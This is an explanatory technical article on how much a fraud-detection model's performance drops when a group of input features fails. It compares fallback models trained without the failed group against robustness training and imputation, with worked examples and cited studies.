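# Predicting how much a model loses when groups of input features go missing: fallback models and robustness training

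## What happens to a model when a group of its inputs fails?

A prediction model takes a fixed list of facts about a case, called inputs or features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Developers fit the model on past cases whose outcomes they know, then deploy it to answer live requests. The inputs often come from several sources, such as a company's own database, a credit bureau, and a bank. Inputs from the same source tend to fail together, and a set of such inputs is called a feature group. When a group fails, the model usually keeps returning numbers, and its operators want to know how much worse those numbers have become.

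Ideally, operators would know how much a model's performance will drop before a group of its inputs fails. In *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference*, Polleti, Sassi Del Sant and colleagues (2025) argue that operators can know this if they switch to a fallback model that was trained without the failed group and whose performance they have already measured. According to the paper, "one cannot anticipate the performance drop" if operators instead keep the main model, which serves requests when every group is available, and rely on training meant to make it robust. Whether this contrast holds depends a good deal on what the model receives during the failure and how one measures the drop.

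### One request through an outage

In an invented example, a company moves money from customers' bank accounts to merchants and bears the loss when a payment turns out to be fraudulent. Its fraud model uses three groups of features, each from a different supplier. Bank-account data (the balance, the age of the account, recent overdrafts) come from the customer's bank. Device data (the IP address, the type of phone) come from a device-recognition firm. Payment history (how many recent payments the customer has made, how many bounced) comes from a firm that pools records from many merchants. The example is close to the business of Trustly, the payments company where Polleti and his co-authors work. Trustly connects to more than 99% of US financial institutions, and each is a separate data supplier that can fail by itself.

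A customer asks to pay $400, and the company's server calls all three suppliers at once. The device data and the payment history arrive in a fraction of a second, but the bank's interface is down and the call to it times out. The merchant is waiting for a decision. Refusing every such payment would turn away honest customers, and approving every one would reward fraudsters who notice the outage, so the server runs the model anyway. But the developers fitted the model on rows of, say, forty columns, twelve of which come from the bank, so the server has to fill those twelve with something.

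When an input fails, the model may receive an empty field, which some kinds of model accept and others reject with an error. It may instead receive a default value. On the data platform Databricks, a team can set defaults for the inputs that the system looks up, and the example in Microsoft's *Feature Serving endpoints* sets a customer's age to 18 and membership tier to "bronze". The model processes that default age exactly as it would the age of a customer who really is 18.

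The software may also supply a stale value. Many companies keep inputs ready for live requests in a database called a feature store. According to Google Cloud's *Online serving*, its older feature store returns the latest non-null value when the newest value is null, and Google Cloud's *Serve features from online store* describes a similar rule for the current one. For the $400 payment, the model might then receive the balance from the customer's last visit, which could be a day or several months old. An old balance may do a lot of harm, although an old figure for the age of the account does little.

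A failed input can also supply a wrong value. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* retells an example based on a real outage at Google. A call for data began to fail on part of the traffic and returned the error code −1. The input was an integer and −1 was a permitted value, so on the surface everything looked normal.

### Failures that the system knows about and failures that it does not

Polleti and colleagues distinguish four failures. Data may be absent because a supplier is unavailable, or corrupted by some other fault. The model itself may be unavailable, or it may answer too slowly. This section covers absent and corrupted data. A dead or slow model server calls for retries and spare capacity, and training the main model differently does not help. Fallback models can help with server failures too, which is a reason to keep some regardless of how predictable they are.

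The best response depends mostly on whether the system receives a signal that something is wrong. In a declared absence, the group is marked as missing, whereas in a silent corruption, the system receives wrong values that look valid. Feast, an open-source feature store, has status codes that a server can act on, which mark a value as present, null, not found or too old. But a declared absence can become a silent corruption if software later fills in a default value and drops the status.

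Inputs can be silently corrupted for weeks. The US consumer-finance regulator, CFPB (2025), found that the credit bureau Equifax introduced a coding error on March 17, 2022 that persisted until April 8. The error made inputs that depend on the date, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, count from a fixed date instead of the current one. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low. Equifax also sold some of the wrong inputs to other firms, whose models may have produced wrong scores from them, presumably with no empty field or failed call to reveal the problem. The values used to replace missing inputs can also be corrupted, as one engineer had found in the interview study *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024).

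Monitoring can turn a corrupted input that nobody has noticed into a missing input that operators know about. Meta (2024) describes systems that monitor the inputs of its advertising models for anomalies and automatically keep abnormal ones out of use. Such alarms are hard to tune, though. In *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier system at Meta that alerted engineers whenever the share of filled-in values for an input fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that the engineers silenced it.

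Inputs can be missing from the training data or at prediction time. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007) draw this distinction in *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* and observe that research had mostly dealt with gaps in the training data. In the fraud example, the bank data are missing only at prediction time. The training data include no rows without them, so the model has not learned how to handle such rows.

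The distinction becomes less clear during a long outage, because many companies retrain their models every few hours or days on recent live data. In the Google example, the −1s went into later training data. Shankar and colleagues add that the data engineers set aside to check the retrained model probably contain the same corruption, so the model passes the check.

### Three ways to respond

The operators can give the model a substitute value for each missing input. Estimating that value is called imputation. The simplest choice is a constant, such as zero, the average, or the most common category. A more careful method uses a second model to predict the missing input from the inputs that remain. C4.5, a program for building decision trees, avoids choosing a single value by sending the case down every branch the missing input could have selected and averaging the results, weighted by how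 common each branch was in training. Another option is a value that occurs nowhere else, such as −999, which lets the model use the fact that the input is missing as information about the case. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost prefer this when the chance that an input is missing depends on the outcome, and does so in the same way in training and in use. Methods that predict the missing input have more difficulty when a whole group fails. An account's age may help predict its balance, but both come from the bank and both are missing, so the estimate has to rely on the device data and the payment history.

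Developers can train the main model to handle the failure. Robustness training is any change to the main model's training that is meant to keep it accurate when inputs are missing or corrupted. For example, developers might delete the bank data from some of the training rows so that the model also learns to work from the other two groups. One model then serves every request, so operators don't have to switch models when the bank data is unavailable. They still have to fill the twelve bank columns, and they should use the same placeholder values that replaced the deleted data in training.

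They can also switch to a fallback model, which older literature calls a "reduced-feature model". The company would keep a second fraud model, fitted only on device data and payment history, and send the $400 payment to it once the call to the bank had timed out. This model needs no fill-in values because it doesn't use the bank's data. Such models are in commercial use. Socure's *FAQs* for its fraud score mention an alternative version for clients who cannot supply an IP address. Someone or something must notice the failure before switching, so this approach suits declared absence much better than silent corruption. Engineers also use the word "fallback" more broadly. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, lists a model with fewer inputs as one fallback to use when the main model is uncertain, whether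 or not an input is missing.

### Measuring the drop

Developers need to measure this on cases the model has not seen, so they fit the model on some of their past cases and score it on the rest, called the held-out data. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, for instance, fitted their models on a random 70% of each data set and scored them on the other 30%, and did this ten times.

One possible score is accuracy, the share of cases that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection, because if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that labels every payment genuine is 99.9% accurate. For predictions that are quantities or probabilities, a common choice is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values, so lower is better. If the model gives a fraudulent payment (which counts as 1) a 0.8 probability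 of fraud, the squared error for that payment is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

Two other measures depend only on how the model ranks the cases. Suppose the held-out data contain ten payments, two of them fraudulent, and the model ranks the frauds as the first and fourth most suspicious. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud ranks above a randomly chosen genuine payment. There are 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of a fraud and a genuine payment, and the model orders 14 of them correctly, so the AUC is 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

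The PR-AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of payments so far that are frauds, and recall is the share of all frauds found so far. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each fraud. Here the frauds are in first and fourth place, so the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75. In a large sample, random guessing scores roughly the share of payments that are frauds, which is close to zero in real data.

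When the bank data fail, the same model, with defaults in the bank's columns, ranks the two frauds second and sixth. The AUC falls to 11/16, or 0.69, and the PR-AUC falls to the average of 1/2 and 2/6, or 0.42. The drop is the main model's performance with all inputs minus the performance obtained during a failure, which here is 0.19 in AUC and 0.33 in PR-AUC. Published figures need some care because the size of the drop depends on the measure. Polleti and colleagues report that the largest gap between their main model and a fallback trained without one feature group is about 9.09% in PR-AUC, but they don't say whether that means percentage points or a share of the main model's score.

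*Beyond the technical challenges for deploying Machine Learning solutions* (2017) warns that losing a single data source may reduce a whole system's performance to zero. Shankar and colleagues note that when an unimportant input breaks, performance usually stays the same. Both can be true because the size of the drop depends on what information the lost inputs provided and on what the model does without them.

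When inputs go missing, the drop in performance has two parts. The unavoidable loss is the part that even the best possible model would have, because the information is gone. The excess loss is the rest, which arises because the model in use is not the best one for the remaining inputs. For example, suppose the bank supplies only whether an account is new, and half of all accounts are new. Payments from new accounts are fraudulent 30% of the time and other payments 10% (unrealistic rates, chosen for easy arithmetic). With the bank data, the model predicts 0.3 or 0.1. Without them, the best prediction is 0.2 for everyone, which is off by 0.1 each time, so the unavoidable loss is an increase of 0.1² = 0.01 in mean squared error. If the server instead fills in the default "not new", the main model predicts 0.1 for everyone. This is right for old accounts but off by 0.2 for new ones, so the error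 rises by 0.2² = 0.04 on half of the cases, or 0.02 on average. Half of that increase is excess loss, which predicting 0.2 would have avoided.

More generally, let *m* be the best prediction from all inputs, *r* the best prediction from the inputs that remain, and *g* the prediction that the model in use makes during the failure. If the main model predicts *m* when nothing is missing, then under mean squared error

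drop = average of (*m* − *r*)² + average of (*r* − *g*)²

where the first term is the unavoidable loss and the second the excess loss. Nobody has *r* itself, and the natural stand-in is a model trained on the remaining inputs. *TabFSBench* (2025), a benchmark for models whose inputs change or disappear, makes this comparison. It found a consistent gap between models trained on the original inputs and models trained on the reduced ones, and the gap widened as the shift in the inputs grew. That gap is an estimate of the excess loss.

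The formula holds exactly only if *g* uses nothing beyond the remaining inputs and the failed inputs are missing completely at random, meaning that whether an input is missing does not depend on the case's inputs or outcome. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost make the second assumption in most of their experiments but concede that it may not hold in practice.

Bank data probably doesn't go missing at random. Open Banking's *API Performance Stats* cover 19 British bank brands, and only 0.48% of calls to them failed in September 2026. But the interface for account data was available 96.67% of the time at Coutts, 97.33% at Bank of Ireland UK and 100% at Bank of Scotland. Payments that arrive without their bank data are therefore more likely than others to come from particular banks. If fraud is more or less common among those banks' customers, averaging over all the held-out data may give the wrong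 estimate of the drop in the model's performance.

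## Why can a fallback model's performance be known in advance?

A fallback model trained without the bank data gives the $400 payment the same score whether the bank's interface is up or down. Polleti and colleagues build on this fact to argue that "fallback models are more predictable than robustness techniques applied to the main model". They support this with two claims about what happens when a feature group fails. The first is that a fallback that does not use the group "will not have its predictive performance affected". The second, quoted earlier, is that nobody can anticipate the main model's drop. The first claim almost follows from the definition of a fallback, given a few premises that the paper mostly leaves unstated, but the second needs its own evidence.

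Fallback models were not new. Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed five software architects about designs that keep machine learning systems running. In one design they considered, which comes from traditional software, a second model takes over when a check finds the first to be faulty. They worried that the second model might share the first one's defects. A fallback trained without the failed feature group cannot depend on that group, though it may share many other defects with the main model.

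### The argument

Let *u* be the inputs that remain, *v* the inputs in the failed group and *y* the outcome. The fallback's prediction is *h*(*u*). Its expected loss is the average penalty for its errors (the squared error, say) over all the cases it will serve:

expected loss = sum over all *u* and *y* of P(*u*, *y*) × loss(*h*(*u*), *y*)

where P(*u*, *y*) is how often that combination of remaining inputs and outcome occurs. The failed group *v* appears nowhere in the formula. An outage may blank out the bank's twelve values, a coding error may garble them and a fraudster may forge them. As long as the device data, the payment history and the outcomes follow the same distribution as before, the fallback's expected loss is the same in all of these cases. The main model's prediction depends on both *u* and *v*, so its loss depends on P(*u*, *v*, *y*), which each of these failures changes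 in a different way.

The argument also covers AUC and PR-AUC, because both depend only on the model's scores and the outcomes. It requires developers to identify correctly which columns belong to the group. For example, a column that divides the payment amount by the account balance belongs to the bank's group, so developers have to remove it too.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, use the same fact to prove a guarantee against tampering. They split the features among several small models, so that no two models share a feature, and let the models vote. An attacker who alters one feature can change at most one vote. If seven of nine models vote "genuine" and two vote "fraud", an attacker who controls two features can at worst reduce the majority for "genuine" to 5 to 4. On a weather data set, the median prediction was provably safe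 against tampering with any four features, compared with one feature for the best earlier method.

A fallback model's guarantee also covers its training data, which matters during long outages. Retraining the fallback on rows that contain error codes, like those in the Google example, would not harm it, because its developers delete the column with the codes before fitting it.

A more general version of the argument covers models that move between environments. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, call a predictor stable if the relation between its inputs and the outcome is the same in every environment. They prove that in linear systems with normally distributed variables, a stable predictor has the same mean squared error in every environment. They also trained models on real data to predict hourly bike rentals in one season and tested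 them in the other three. The errors of a model that used only humidity and wind speed, which a search had picked out as stable, still varied over a range of 35, compared with 105 for a model with all the weather inputs. A fallback's score should change less in a short outage than the stable model's did across seasons, because a new season changes the weather and the riders, whereas a broken bank interface doesn't by itself change anything about the customers.

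### What has to be true

The payments that reach the fallback must resemble the ones developers measured it on, in both their remaining inputs and their outcomes. These payments don't match if the bank that fails has unusual customers. PR-AUC is particularly sensitive to such differences because it changes with the fraud rate, even when the model separates frauds from genuine payments equally well. Siblini and colleagues (2019) show this on simulated data in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* and note that in some applications the rate can change tenfold from one day to the next.

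Suppose a fallback flags 80% of frauds and 1% of genuine payments. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, about 45% of the flagged payments are frauds. If the fraud rate falls to 0.1%, only 7% are, even though the model still flags the same shares of frauds and genuine payments. Siblini and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the false alarms to match a chosen fraud rate. Operators could use the same correction before an outage to calculate the fallback's score at several plausible fraud rates.

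The system must also switch to the fallback. Polleti and colleagues call this routing trivial once an incident is open and the feature group has been flagged as unhealthy. According to *Securing Pay by Bank* (Polleti, 2025), Trustly's system switches automatically. In other systems, detecting the problem may be the hard part. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. Teams in five of the groups tracked statistics on the inputs that reached the model, such as the share of empty values, but only one group mentioned tracking how fresh the stored inputs were. A count of empty values would reveal the bank's timeout but not a balance that is several months old.

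If the switch catches a share *s* of the affected requests, then

expected loss during the failure = *s* × (fallback's loss) + (1 − *s*) × (main model's loss on the broken inputs)

and the developers have measured only the first of these losses. The second can be very large. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, prove that when values go missing at a new rate and nothing marks them as missing, the linear model that was best on the old data can do arbitrarily worse than always predicting the average. A fallback's predictable score is therefore not much comfort to a company that often fails to notice broken inputs.

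Finally, the fallback must be up to date. A score applies to one fitted model at one time, and a company that retrains its main model every day may forget a fallback it almost never uses. SE-ML recommends testing, versioning and reviewing fallbacks in the same way as the primary model, and considers an untested fallback worse than none. The section on real outages covers how each of these premises fails.

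Even a current and carefully tested model can do worse in live use than its offline score suggests. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest removes unneeded inputs from its recommendation models. The team retrained three versions of a search model, leaving out 32, 48 and 59 features respectively. All three looked as good as the original on held-out data. In a live experiment, though, the version without 59 features failed the company's checks, and the team settled on removing 48, or 43.2% of the total. Because these checks included measures of user behaviour, the failure doesn't necessarily mean the held-out score was inaccurate.

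### Measuring the fallback, and the error in the measurement

Developers fit and score the fallback on past payments with the twelve bank columns deleted, so they don't have to wait for an outage or guess what the bank's interface will return when it breaks.

Suppose the fallback classifies 86% of 10,000 held-out cases correctly. A different 10,000 cases would give a slightly different figure, so the developers should report a range. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval, which appears in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), is

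*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the measured accuracy and *n* the number of test cases. Here the square root is about 0.0035, so the interval is 86% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points. If the developers repeated the exercise with many test sets, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. There are better formulas for small samples, such as the Wilson interval, but *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) confirms that it converges to the simple one as the sample grows. At 10,000 cases the difference is negligible.

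André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, explain that the width of such intervals typically shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases. With 1,000 cases the margin would be 2.2 points, and with 100,000 it would be 0.2. They also distinguish uncertainty about one trained model from uncertainty about the training procedure, which includes the effects of different training data and random seeds. The interval above applies to one trained model, so the company needs a new score each time it retrains its fallback.

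For fraud models the margin is usually much wider, because frauds are rare. *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, by Boyd, Eng and Page, recommends two simple intervals for PR-AUC. One is the formula above with the PR-AUC as *p* and the number of frauds, rather than the number of payments, as *n*. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 10,000 held-out payments contain about ten frauds, and the margin for a PR-AUC of 0.40 is 0.30, which is nearly useless. With a million payments and 1,000 frauds, the margin falls to 0.03.

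Operators mainly want to know the drop, which is the difference between the two models' scores. Developers can measure it more precisely by testing both models on the same held-out cases than by using separate sets. Suppose the main model gets 88% of 10,000 cases right and the fallback gets 86%. If only the main model is right on 400 cases and only the fallback is right on 200, the drop is 2 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5 points. With separate sets of 10,000 cases, the margin would be about 0.9 points.

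More data cannot fix every error. In three of the focus groups run by Leest and colleagues, practitioners said that their system's own decisions hid outcomes they needed. In the fraud example, the main model refuses some payments because of the bank data. Nobody learns whether those payments were fraudulent, so they are missing from the held-out data. During an outage, the fallback must classify similar payments without the bank data, and it may do worse on them than its held-out score suggests.

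### A steady score can still be a low one

A failure doesn't change the fallback's own performance, but the fallback is still worse than the main model, so predictions get worse as soon as the company switches to it. In the earlier example of new and old accounts, the fallback's mean squared error is 0.16 both before and during the outage, while the main model's is 0.15 with the bank data. The developers can know the size of this drop in advance, but choosing a predictable model doesn't prevent it.

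A steadier model can also have a higher average error. In the bike-rental test, the model with the stable inputs had a mean squared error of 58 in the new seasons, while the more erratic model with all the inputs averaged 51. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the value of stability depends on how worried one is about large shifts.

Polleti and colleagues acknowledge that fallbacks perform worse. Trustly keeps one for each critical feature group, and the worst of these has the PR-AUC gap of about 9.09% mentioned earlier. If every model service is down, Trustly uses a small last-resort model with fewer features, which developers have hard-coded into the main application. Its PR-AUC gap was 58.06%, but less than 0.00001% of Trustly's volume is exposed to this scenario. Trustly assesses millions of payments a month. At five million, the last-resort model would handle less than one payment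 every two months.

It is unclear whether these gaps are percentage points or shares of the main model's score, and the difference matters. If the main model's PR-AUC were 0.70, the worst of the ordinary fallbacks would score 0.61 if the gaps are percentage points and 0.64 if they are shares. The last resort would score 0.12 or 0.29, respectively. The paper also gives no margin of error and no count of the frauds in the test data. With only 100 frauds, a PR-AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of 0.09, about as large as the gap for the worst ordinary fallback. Trustly presumably has many more frauds than that to test on.

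The case study also doesn't test the paper's main contrast between fallback models and robustness training. It doesn't compare any fallback's score during an actual outage with the score measured beforehand. This is a modest gap for the claim about fallbacks, since the argument for it is sound wherever its premises hold. The claim about robustness training has no such argument behind it, and the paper includes no test of a main model trained for robustness. Polleti and colleagues instead reason that machine learning can fail in unexpected ways, that it is hard to anticipate all of them, and that guarantees of robustness remain an open problem. All of this may be true, but it concerns a model's behaviour across every possible failure, while an operator who asks what happens when the bank's twelve columns go blank is asking about a single failure known in advance.

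## Why is the drop harder to foresee when the model still uses the failed group?

When the bank's columns go blank, how much worse the main model's predictions get depends on the value the server fills in and on how much weight the model gives to the bank data. We can't determine either from the model's score on complete data. Both effects appear even in a model with two inputs, where we can work out every error by hand.

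### A model with two inputs

Let *u* be the input that remains and *v* the input that fails. Both follow a normal distribution with average 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so the average of *u* × *v* is 0.8. The outcome is

*y* = *u* + *v* + noise

The noise has mean 0 and variance 0.25 and is unrelated to the inputs, so no model can have a mean squared error below 0.25.

The main model gives each input a weight of 1, which is ideal when both arrive and leaves an error of 0.25. If *v* is missing and the server fills in the average of *v*, 0, the model predicts *u* and is wrong by *v* + noise, so its error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. If *v* gets stuck at 3, the model predicts *u* + 3 and is wrong by *v* − 3 + noise, so its error is 1 + 9 + 0.25 = 10.25.

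The fallback receives only *u*. Its best guess for *v* is 0.8*u*, so its best prediction of *y* is 1.8*u*. The true *v* varies around 0.8*u* with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the error is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, whatever happens to the *v* input.

Now suppose developers train a linear model for robustness by setting *v* to 0 in a random half of the training cases. Let *z* be what this model receives in the place of *v*. The weights *a* on *u* and *b* on *z* that minimise the mean squared error satisfy

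*a* + 0.4*b* = 1.8

0.4*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.9

where 0.4 is the average of *u* × *z*, 0.5 the average of *z*², and 1.8 and 0.9 the averages of *u* × *y* and *z* × *y*. The solution is *a* ≈ 1.59 and *b* ≈ 0.53. When both inputs arrive, this model is wrong by −0.59*u* + 0.47*v* + noise, which gives an error of 0.375. When the server sets *v* to 0, the model is wrong by −0.59*u* + *v* + noise, and the error is 0.655. A *v* stuck at 3 adds another (0.53 × 3)² ≈ 2.52.

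| Model (weights on *u* and *v*) | Both inputs arrive | *v* set to 0 | *v* stuck at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model (1 and 1) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 10.25 |
| Model trained with *v* blank in half the cases (1.59 and 0.53) | 0.375 | 0.655 | 3.18 |
| Fallback (1.8 and none) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The unavoidable loss is 0.61 − 0.25 = 0.36 in both failures, because neither 0 nor 3 carries any information about the true *v*. Anything above 0.61 is excess loss. The main model's drop of 1.00 with a zero is 0.36 unavoidable and 0.64 excess, and its drop of 10.00 with a stuck value is 0.36 unavoidable and 9.64 excess. For the model trained on blanks, the excess loss is only 0.045 with a zero but 2.57 with a stuck value.

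These drops are all relative to 0.25, the lowest possible error with both inputs. The model trained on blanks already has an error of 0.375 on complete data, so its error rises by only 0.28 when *v* is blank, which is less than the unavoidable loss. Its average error is lower than that of the main model with zeros only if *v* is missing from more than about 17% of requests, and calls to British banks fail far less often than that. Blanking *v* less often in training would reduce both the extra error on complete data and the protection when *v* is missing.

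### The right fill-in value

The main model can match the fallback without retraining. If the server fills in 0.8*u* instead of 0, the main model predicts *u* + 0.8*u* = 1.8*u*, as the fallback does, and its error is 0.61. So all of its excess loss when the server fills in 0 comes from the choice of fill-in value.

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, give the general rule that a model should return its expected prediction, which is the average of its predictions over the values the missing input might have, given the inputs that remain. Filling in the missing input's average value produces this expected prediction for a linear model if the inputs are independent, but here they are correlated. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, the average can be the wrong value to fill in even if the inputs are independent.

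The right value also depends on the population. Khosravi and colleagues describe two populations in which the same logistic regression gives exactly the right probability for every complete case. When one input is missing and the other equals 1, the true probability of a positive outcome is 47% in one population and 35% in the other. The model's weights alone are therefore not enough to predict the drop.

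Filling in zeros doesn't always add much loss, though. *Random features models* (Ayme, Boyer and colleagues, 2024) splits the loss in the same way for linear models when zeros replace missing values in both training and use. It assumes that each input is a random mixture of hidden factors and goes missing independently of the others. With 10 inputs, 100 hidden factors and 20% of values missing, its formula gives an excess loss of at most about 8% of the unavoidable loss. With 1,000 inputs, the unavoidable loss almost vanishes because the remaining inputs determine all the factors, so nearly all of the small loss that remains is excess. A failed supplier is a harder case because it removes many related inputs at once.

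### Equally good models with different drops

Suppose now that *u* and *v* have a correlation of 1 and are always equal. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give identical predictions and an error of 0.25 on complete data, so no held-out test can distinguish them. But if *v* fails and the server fills in 0, the error grows by the square of the weight on *v*, which is 0, 1 or 4. The weights (5, −3) fit just as well and would add 9. All of these increases are excess loss, because *u* still contains all the information in *v* and the unavoidable loss is therefore zero.

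The final weights can depend on the starting weights, which are usually random in neural networks. Many models learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Here *u* and *v* are identical, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If the weights start at (0.5, −0.5), they end at (1.5, 0.5), and losing *v* adds 0.25 to the error. If they start at (−0.5, 0.5), they end at (0.5, 1.5), and losing *v* adds 2.25, nine times as much.

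The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. At 0.99, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have an error of 0.27 on complete data, barely worse than the best possible 0.25. When *v* is blank, the error is still 0.27 for (2, 0) but 4.23 for (0, 2).

Training on blanks removes the ambiguity in this example. With a correlation of 1 and *v* blank in half of the training cases, the only weights that minimise the error are (2, 0), and a model with these weights loses nothing when *v* fails. Ordinary training does not favour them over other weights with the same error. This suggests that robustness training can make the drop predictable, at least for the failure that the developers trained for.

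D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models can behave very differently on other data, and arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, determine which one the developers get.

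*Modality Competition* (2022) proves a similar result for a simplified neural network that learns from two sources together, such as images and sound. For each class of outcome, small differences in the random starting weights determine which source the network learns to use, and it barely learns from the other. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) proposes an extra training stage to set these weights deliberately.

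Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure this ambiguity. They scramble an input, so that each case gets its value from another case, and divide the model's error by its error on intact data. They then look for the lowest and highest ratios among all models that predict almost as well as a reference model. In the example with a correlation of 1, the ratio is 1 for the weights (2, 0), 9 for (1, 1) and 33 for (0, 2). Developers can use this range to see how much the drop could vary before choosing a model. Fisher and colleagues can compute the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but they leave neural networks as an open problem.

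### How much do real models vary?

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 neural networks (three designs with five random seeds each) on hospital records to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They then altered the test records by moving all entries to a different time of day and deleting every blood test outside a basic panel of seven.

On unaltered records from midnight to 6 a.m., the five networks of one design (LSTM) had PR-AUCs within 0.21 points of each other, on a 0-to-100 scale that adjusts for how common the condition is. On the altered records, they lost 1.18 to 1.79 points. Across all 15 networks, the drop ranged from 1.09 to 2.45 points. This is direct evidence that similar models can lose different amounts, although the test both removed inputs and changed the times.

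Individual decisions varied more than the averages did. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the afternoon and deleted the blood tests, two LSTM networks that differed only in their random seed stopped giving 1,400 and 1,206 of their warnings, respectively. Only 423 of the lost warnings were the same. An operator who knows the average drop may still not know which patients or payments the model will get wrong.

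The same data include a real case like the example of two identical inputs. D'Amour and colleagues trained another network without the time of day, and it scored 36.8, slightly above the range of the 15 networks that had it. This network could still tell the time of day from the other inputs with 85% accuracy. Removing the time of day therefore caused no visible unavoidable loss, yet networks trained with it did worse when the times were wrong.

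Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, provide the most direct measurements of the effect of losing a whole group of inputs. They trained models on text and images, then removed every image at test time. As fallbacks to compare against, they trained models of the same designs without the images. They did this for 27 combinations of model and data set, with three training runs each, and measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

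Removing the images lowered the full models' scores by 4.74 points on average. The text-only models scored an average of 1.43 points below the full models with images, which is an estimate of the unavoidable loss. The other 3.31 points, about 70% of the drop, were excess loss. Without images, the text-only model had a higher average score than the full model in all 27 combinations.

The scores on complete data predicted the drop poorly. On a data set of hateful memes, three otherwise similar models that combined text and images in different ways scored 69.46, 67.98 and 68.82 with the images. Without them, the first two models lost 0.50 and 0.41 points, but the third lost 11.19. The third model used cross-attention, which lets the text and the image each affect how the network processes the other.

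For a given design and data set, however, the drop was fairly repeatable. The cross-attention model's largest drop was 20.29 points, on a data set about whether a sentence matches a picture. Its score without images had a standard deviation of 0.38 points between runs, compared with 0.10 with images and 0.08 for the text-only model. Scores varied more without images than with them in all 27 combinations, as expected from underspecification, but the standard deviation was never more than 0.88 points. These figures come from only three runs each, so another run might still show a larger drop.

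Sui and colleagues also trained three of the designs on that data set to predict both with and without the image. The cross-attention model's score without images rose from 66.35 to 79.92, while its score with images fell by 0.94 points. For all three designs, scores without images also varied less between runs, with the standard deviation falling from 0.70 to 0.13 in one case. Training for the failure had also made the result better and more consistent in the two-input example.

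Seeds can matter much more when the data change in ways the models weren't trained for. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six speech-recognition models that differed only in their seed had word error rates within 0.04 points of each other on recordings like their training data. On recordings from a different collection, their error rates spanned 8.57 points. No input was missing in either case, so this is evidence about unfamiliar inputs in general and doesn't measure the loss from a missing feature group.

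The closest recent evidence for models that use tabular data, as most fraud models do, is indirect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, the inputs that mattered most generally differed more across networks when the starting weights varied than when the order of the training data varied or when different parts of the network were randomly switched off. They didn't measure how much performance fell when inputs were removed, but networks that rely on different inputs would presumably lose different amounts.

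### Can nobody anticipate the drop?

Polleti and colleagues say the drop cannot be foreseen for any model that uses the affected group, even one with some robustness. This is wrong when the system knows the group is missing and always fills in the same value. If it fills in 0 for *v*, the main model's prediction depends only on *u*, and in the example with a correlation of 0.8, the prediction is simply *u*. The argument that the fallback's drop is predictable then applies to the main model too, with the same premises about which cases arrive during the outage. The main model is in effect a worse fallback, with an error of 1.25 compared with 0.61 for the actual fallback.

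Developers can measure both errors in advance on the same held-out cases (the next section explains how). This works despite underspecification because they measure the particular model they are about to deploy. As with a fallback, they have to measure again whenever they retrain, since a new model with the same ordinary score may have a different drop.

A stale value is harder to plan for because its effect depends on its age. In the example, the main model's error for any replacement of *v* is

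error = 0.25 + average of (*v* − value received)²

If the server supplies an old reading that also has average 0 and variance 1, and its correlation with the current reading is *k*, the error is 0.25 + 2(1 − *k*). This is 0.45 for a fairly fresh reading with *k* = 0.9 and 2.25 for one so old that *k* = 0. Using the old reading is better than using the fallback if *k* is above 0.82, and worse than filling in 0 if *k* is below 0.5. Developers could calculate *k* for each age from a log of past readings, so they could predict this drop too if they knew how long the outage would last.

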